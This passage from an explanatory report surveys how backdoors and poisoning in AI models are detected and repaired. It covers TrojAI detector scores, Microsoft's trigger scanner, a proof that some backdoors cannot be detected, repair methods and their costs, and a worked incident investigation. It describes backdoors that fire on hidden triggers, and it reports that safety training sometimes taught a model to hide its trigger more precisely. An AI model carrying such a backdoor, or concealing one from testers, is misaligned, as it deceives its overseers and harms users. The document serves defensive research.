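Other methods examine a model's internal activity while it runs. One TrojAI team studied agents that move through a simulated world containing lava. Clean agents reacted strongly to signs of lava ahead, but poisoned agents did not, even when the trigger was absent. A detector based on this difference worked almost perfectly, including in new environments.

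In language models, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. The researchers had planted the trigger themselves, so they knew which prompts to compare. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes probes that needed no examples of the trigger to detect when a model was about to misbehave. An operator could use such a probe as an alarm while the model is in service. It would not find a backdoor in advance, because it has nothing to detect until somebody presents the trigger.

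### How the TrojAI detectors scored

TrojAI ranked detectors partly by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table shows the best result in each of 17 rounds for methods that Reese and colleagues group under trigger inversion. One of these, the lava detector, doesn't actually reconstruct a trigger.

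| Kind of model | Rounds | Best AUC per round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Models that locate objects in pictures | 2 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Smaller language models for tasks such as judging sentiment | 5 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Agents in a simulated world | 2 | 1.00 |
| Classifiers of Android apps | 1 | 0.99 |
| Classifiers of network traffic | 1 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

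These are the best teams' scores. Other teams did much worse, with AUCs as low as 0.61 for image classifiers. The programme had about 26 rounds, and the table includes only the 17 where these methods worked acceptably or at least had results to report.

A detector with a high AUC can also miss many poisoned models when false alarms must be rare. If the suspicion scores of clean and poisoned models follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.92 catches about 76% of poisoned models when it wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, but only about 37% when it wrongly flags 1%.

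Detectors from one round often failed on models from another, even when the task was the same. Evaluators ran detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. One team's detectors from the earliest of these rounds did well on that round's models, badly on the next round's (though slightly less so than most), and poorly on the last round's. The team's later detectors did better on models from other rounds. Several detectors also scored higher on the models their makers had trained them on than on hidden ones. A company that buys a detector should therefore test it on models unlike those its makers used.

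The perfect score for large language models seems to contradict Reese and colleagues' conclusion that such models are an unsolved "security crisis". The Purdue team's method, one of two that achieved the score, helps explain the apparent contradiction. The team searched for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. A model trained to write a fixed sentence learns to follow each word of that sentence with the next, so it may complete the sentence from the first word even without the trigger. The team tried each token in the vocabulary as a possible first word and looked for continuations to which the model gave unusually high probability.

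In the team's tests on 125 models, this method had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods that also searched for the trigger. But every backdoor in these tests produced a fixed piece of text. The method would have much less to find if a trigger made a model write insecure code or obey dangerous requests, because the wording would differ each time.

### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that people can use without prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, provided they have the model's weights. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner prompts the model with only the special markers from its chat format (Microsoft, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026). The model often responds with fragments of the poisoned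 examples, sometimes including the trigger.

The scanner then adds suspicious strings from these fragments to ordinary prompts. When a string is a real trigger, the model tends to process it almost independently of the rest of the prompt and to produce much more predictable output. The scanner ranks the strings by these two effects.

A test doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, and in some models a single token will do. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful behaviour.

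*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner was also tested on six models with backdoors that produce insecure code, and it recovered a working trigger in most of them. The largest models had 14 billion weights.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a one in 18 chance (0.8^13) of flagging none of the 13. As with filters for poisoned documents, the false-alarm rate matters because poisoned models are probably rare. If ten of a library's 10,000 models are poisoned, a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate will flag about 100 clean ones.

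The scanner may also be less suited to detecting poison from the web. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, and a model may memorise a few hundred pretraining documents less well than fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues' backdoor makes a model write gibberish, which would make its output less predictable, not more.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a backdoored model reveals its backdoor when left to write freely. Only one of 512 short samples was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. However, the trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise, so the model had no exact phrase to memorise.

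### When the tester knows what to fear

Hughes and colleagues gave the tester the weights and a description of the feared behaviour, but no training data and no clean model for comparison. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* defends providing the description by arguing that countless harmless inputs, such as a request to answer in Spanish, also change any model's output abruptly. A search for every abrupt change would therefore mostly find harmless ones.

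The simplest method added about 24,000 random tokens to test prompts, one at a time, and ranked them by how often the feared behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list, so the test shows that a tester can often recognise a trigger that is among the candidates, but not that they could find an unknown one. A tester could try every token in a vocabulary of 100,000, but if the trigger were two tokens long, there would be 10 billion possible pairs.

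More sophisticated searches, which used gradients to construct a trigger, never recovered the planted one, but they found other strings that made the model misbehave. In one model that classified requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the answer. Hughes and colleagues consider such general weakness a warning in itself, and a buyer would have good reason to reject that model whether or not somebody had poisoned it.

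### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. One version uses a digital signature as the trigger. A tester who can only send inputs to the model would have to forge the signature to set off the backdoor, which cryptographers assume is infeasible. Another version remains hidden even from a tester who can read all the weights, but the proof covers only certain simple kinds of model and assumes that a particular mathematical problem is hard.

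In both cases, the attacker controls the training. The theorem means that no efficient test can guarantee that a model from an untrusted supplier is clean. It doesn't show that web poisoning is undetectable, because someone who only plants text on websites cannot build a signature check into the model.

### Repairing the model

A repair has to remove the planted behaviour without ruining the rest of the model. TrojAI combined the two aims in a score called fidelity:

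*fidelity* = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of ordinary accuracy kept)

A repair can be scored by multiplying the share of the attack's success it removes by the share of the model's accuracy it keeps. If it cuts the attack's success rate from 90% to 9% and the model's accuracy from 80% to 76%, the score is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. In one test on image classifiers, deleting weights scored 0.52. It also harmed clean models, which then classified just 51% of ordinary pictures correctly. A method that corrected the model's internal activity scored at least 0.94, but its makers had first trained it on 144 poisoned and 144 clean classifiers.

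The general repair that takes the least computing is further training on clean data. By a common estimate, the computing needed to train a given model is proportional to the number of tokens, so fine-tuning it on 100,000 examples of 500 tokens takes about one five-thousandth of the computing needed to pretrain it on 260 billion tokens. But as the experiments on post-training showed, a backdoor may fade only slowly unless the examples contradict it. Reese and colleagues also cite Hubinger and colleagues' finding that training against harmful outputs sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor instead of removing it.

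Deleting weights from language models gave mixed results too. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of certain components, the success rate of backdoors that suppress refusals fell from about 21% to between 7% and 10%, but the models kept only about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that make a model write negative answers were harder to remove, and they succeeded more often than before when the researchers deleted 90% of the weights, even though the models' knowledge scores had fallen to the level of guessing.

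If the tester has found the trigger, the developer can train the model to respond normally to it. The Purdue team did this with recovered triggers and cut a backdoor's success rate from 98.7% to 5.8% in smaller language models. This training takes few resources, although finding the trigger may take many. The developer should also test variations of the trigger, since similar words may still set off the backdoor.

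Another option is to return to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy from before the poisoning. This suits fine-tuning and continual learning, where the developer may know which update was bad. It works less well for pretraining, because the poison is usually scattered throughout the data. If *k* poisoned documents are in random order, the first appears on average after this share of the training:

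1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly through the training data, the first appears about 0.4% of the way through, so a checkpoint saved before it would be almost useless. A checkpoint from 40% of the way through would have been trained on about 100 poisoned documents, which were too few to plant the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The developer would still have to remove the remaining poison and repeat the other 60% of the training.

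Retraining from scratch without the suspect source is the most reliable repair if the developer has found all the poison, but it is also the most expensive. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, pretraining the model with 13 billion weights would cost about $28,000, while pretraining one with 520 billion weights on 11 trillion tokens would cost about $48 million. The developer would then have to repeat the post-training and the safety tests.

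Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain of removing a backdoor completely from a trained model. A developer who repairs a model without retraining it should therefore keep monitoring it.

### Beliefs that have no trigger

Searching for triggers doesn't help find a planted belief or preference, because it affects answers to ordinary questions. Hughes and colleagues trained models to write negatively about one famous person whenever that person came up. In the strongest version at each model size, 55–100% of answers about the person were negative. No special word was involved, so a tester who didn't already suspect that this person was the target would have had nothing to search for.

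A developer could look for unexplained preferences by swapping names in otherwise identical sentences, as Graf and colleagues did. Comparing 1,000 companies in pairs, with 20 sentences for each pair, would take about 10 million tests. A computer could run them, but the results would be hard to interpret because honest reviews also favour some companies. The developer is more likely to learn of a planted belief from a user who notices a false answer and reports it.

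### From a bad answer to its source

Suppose a user reports in September 2026 that an assistant called a certain camping stove safe to burn inside a closed tent. This is false and could kill someone. The company immediately blocks the advice and then investigates:

1. Staff find the original conversation in the logs and repeat the question 50 times with search switched off. The model gives the false advice 18 times, so the answer doesn't depend on a retrieved page.
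2. They search the stored training text and find the claim in 300 comments on 40 websites. If the comments had used very different wording, staff could have used influence tracing to look for them.
3. They check when the crawler collected the comments. The company trains on snapshots from January, April and July, and the comments appear only in April and July. Staff rely on the crawl times because a website owner can change the date shown beside a comment.
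4. They compare the snapshots with the company's models. Model A learned only from January's data, Model B from January's and April's, and Model C from all three. B and C may therefore be affected.
5. They put the same question to Model A. If A gives the same advice just as often, the comments are probably not the main cause.
6. They list everything built from B and C, including customers' fine-tuned versions and any smaller model trained on their answers.

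The April snapshot also contained millions of other new pages, so the matching dates don't prove that the comments caused the false advice. Staff could test whether they did by training two copies of Model A on a sample of the April data, one with the comments and one without. If only the copy trained on the comments gives the false advice, the case that they caused it is much stronger.

The company could then train B and C on accurate safety advice, test them with new wordings of the question and remove the comments from the data for its next model. All this depends on records that the company must have kept before the report arrived:

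| Task | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Reproduce the answer | The prompt, model version, settings and any retrieved pages |
| Find the source | A searchable copy of the training text, with web addresses |
| Compare the dates | The crawl time of each page and the hash of each snapshot |
| List the affected models | The snapshots used for each model, and the models and customers that depend on it |
| Repair and retest | Earlier checkpoints, the order of the training data and a trusted set of test questions |

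A company that kept only the finished weights could still block the false advice and train the model not to give it, but it might collect the same comments again in its next crawl.
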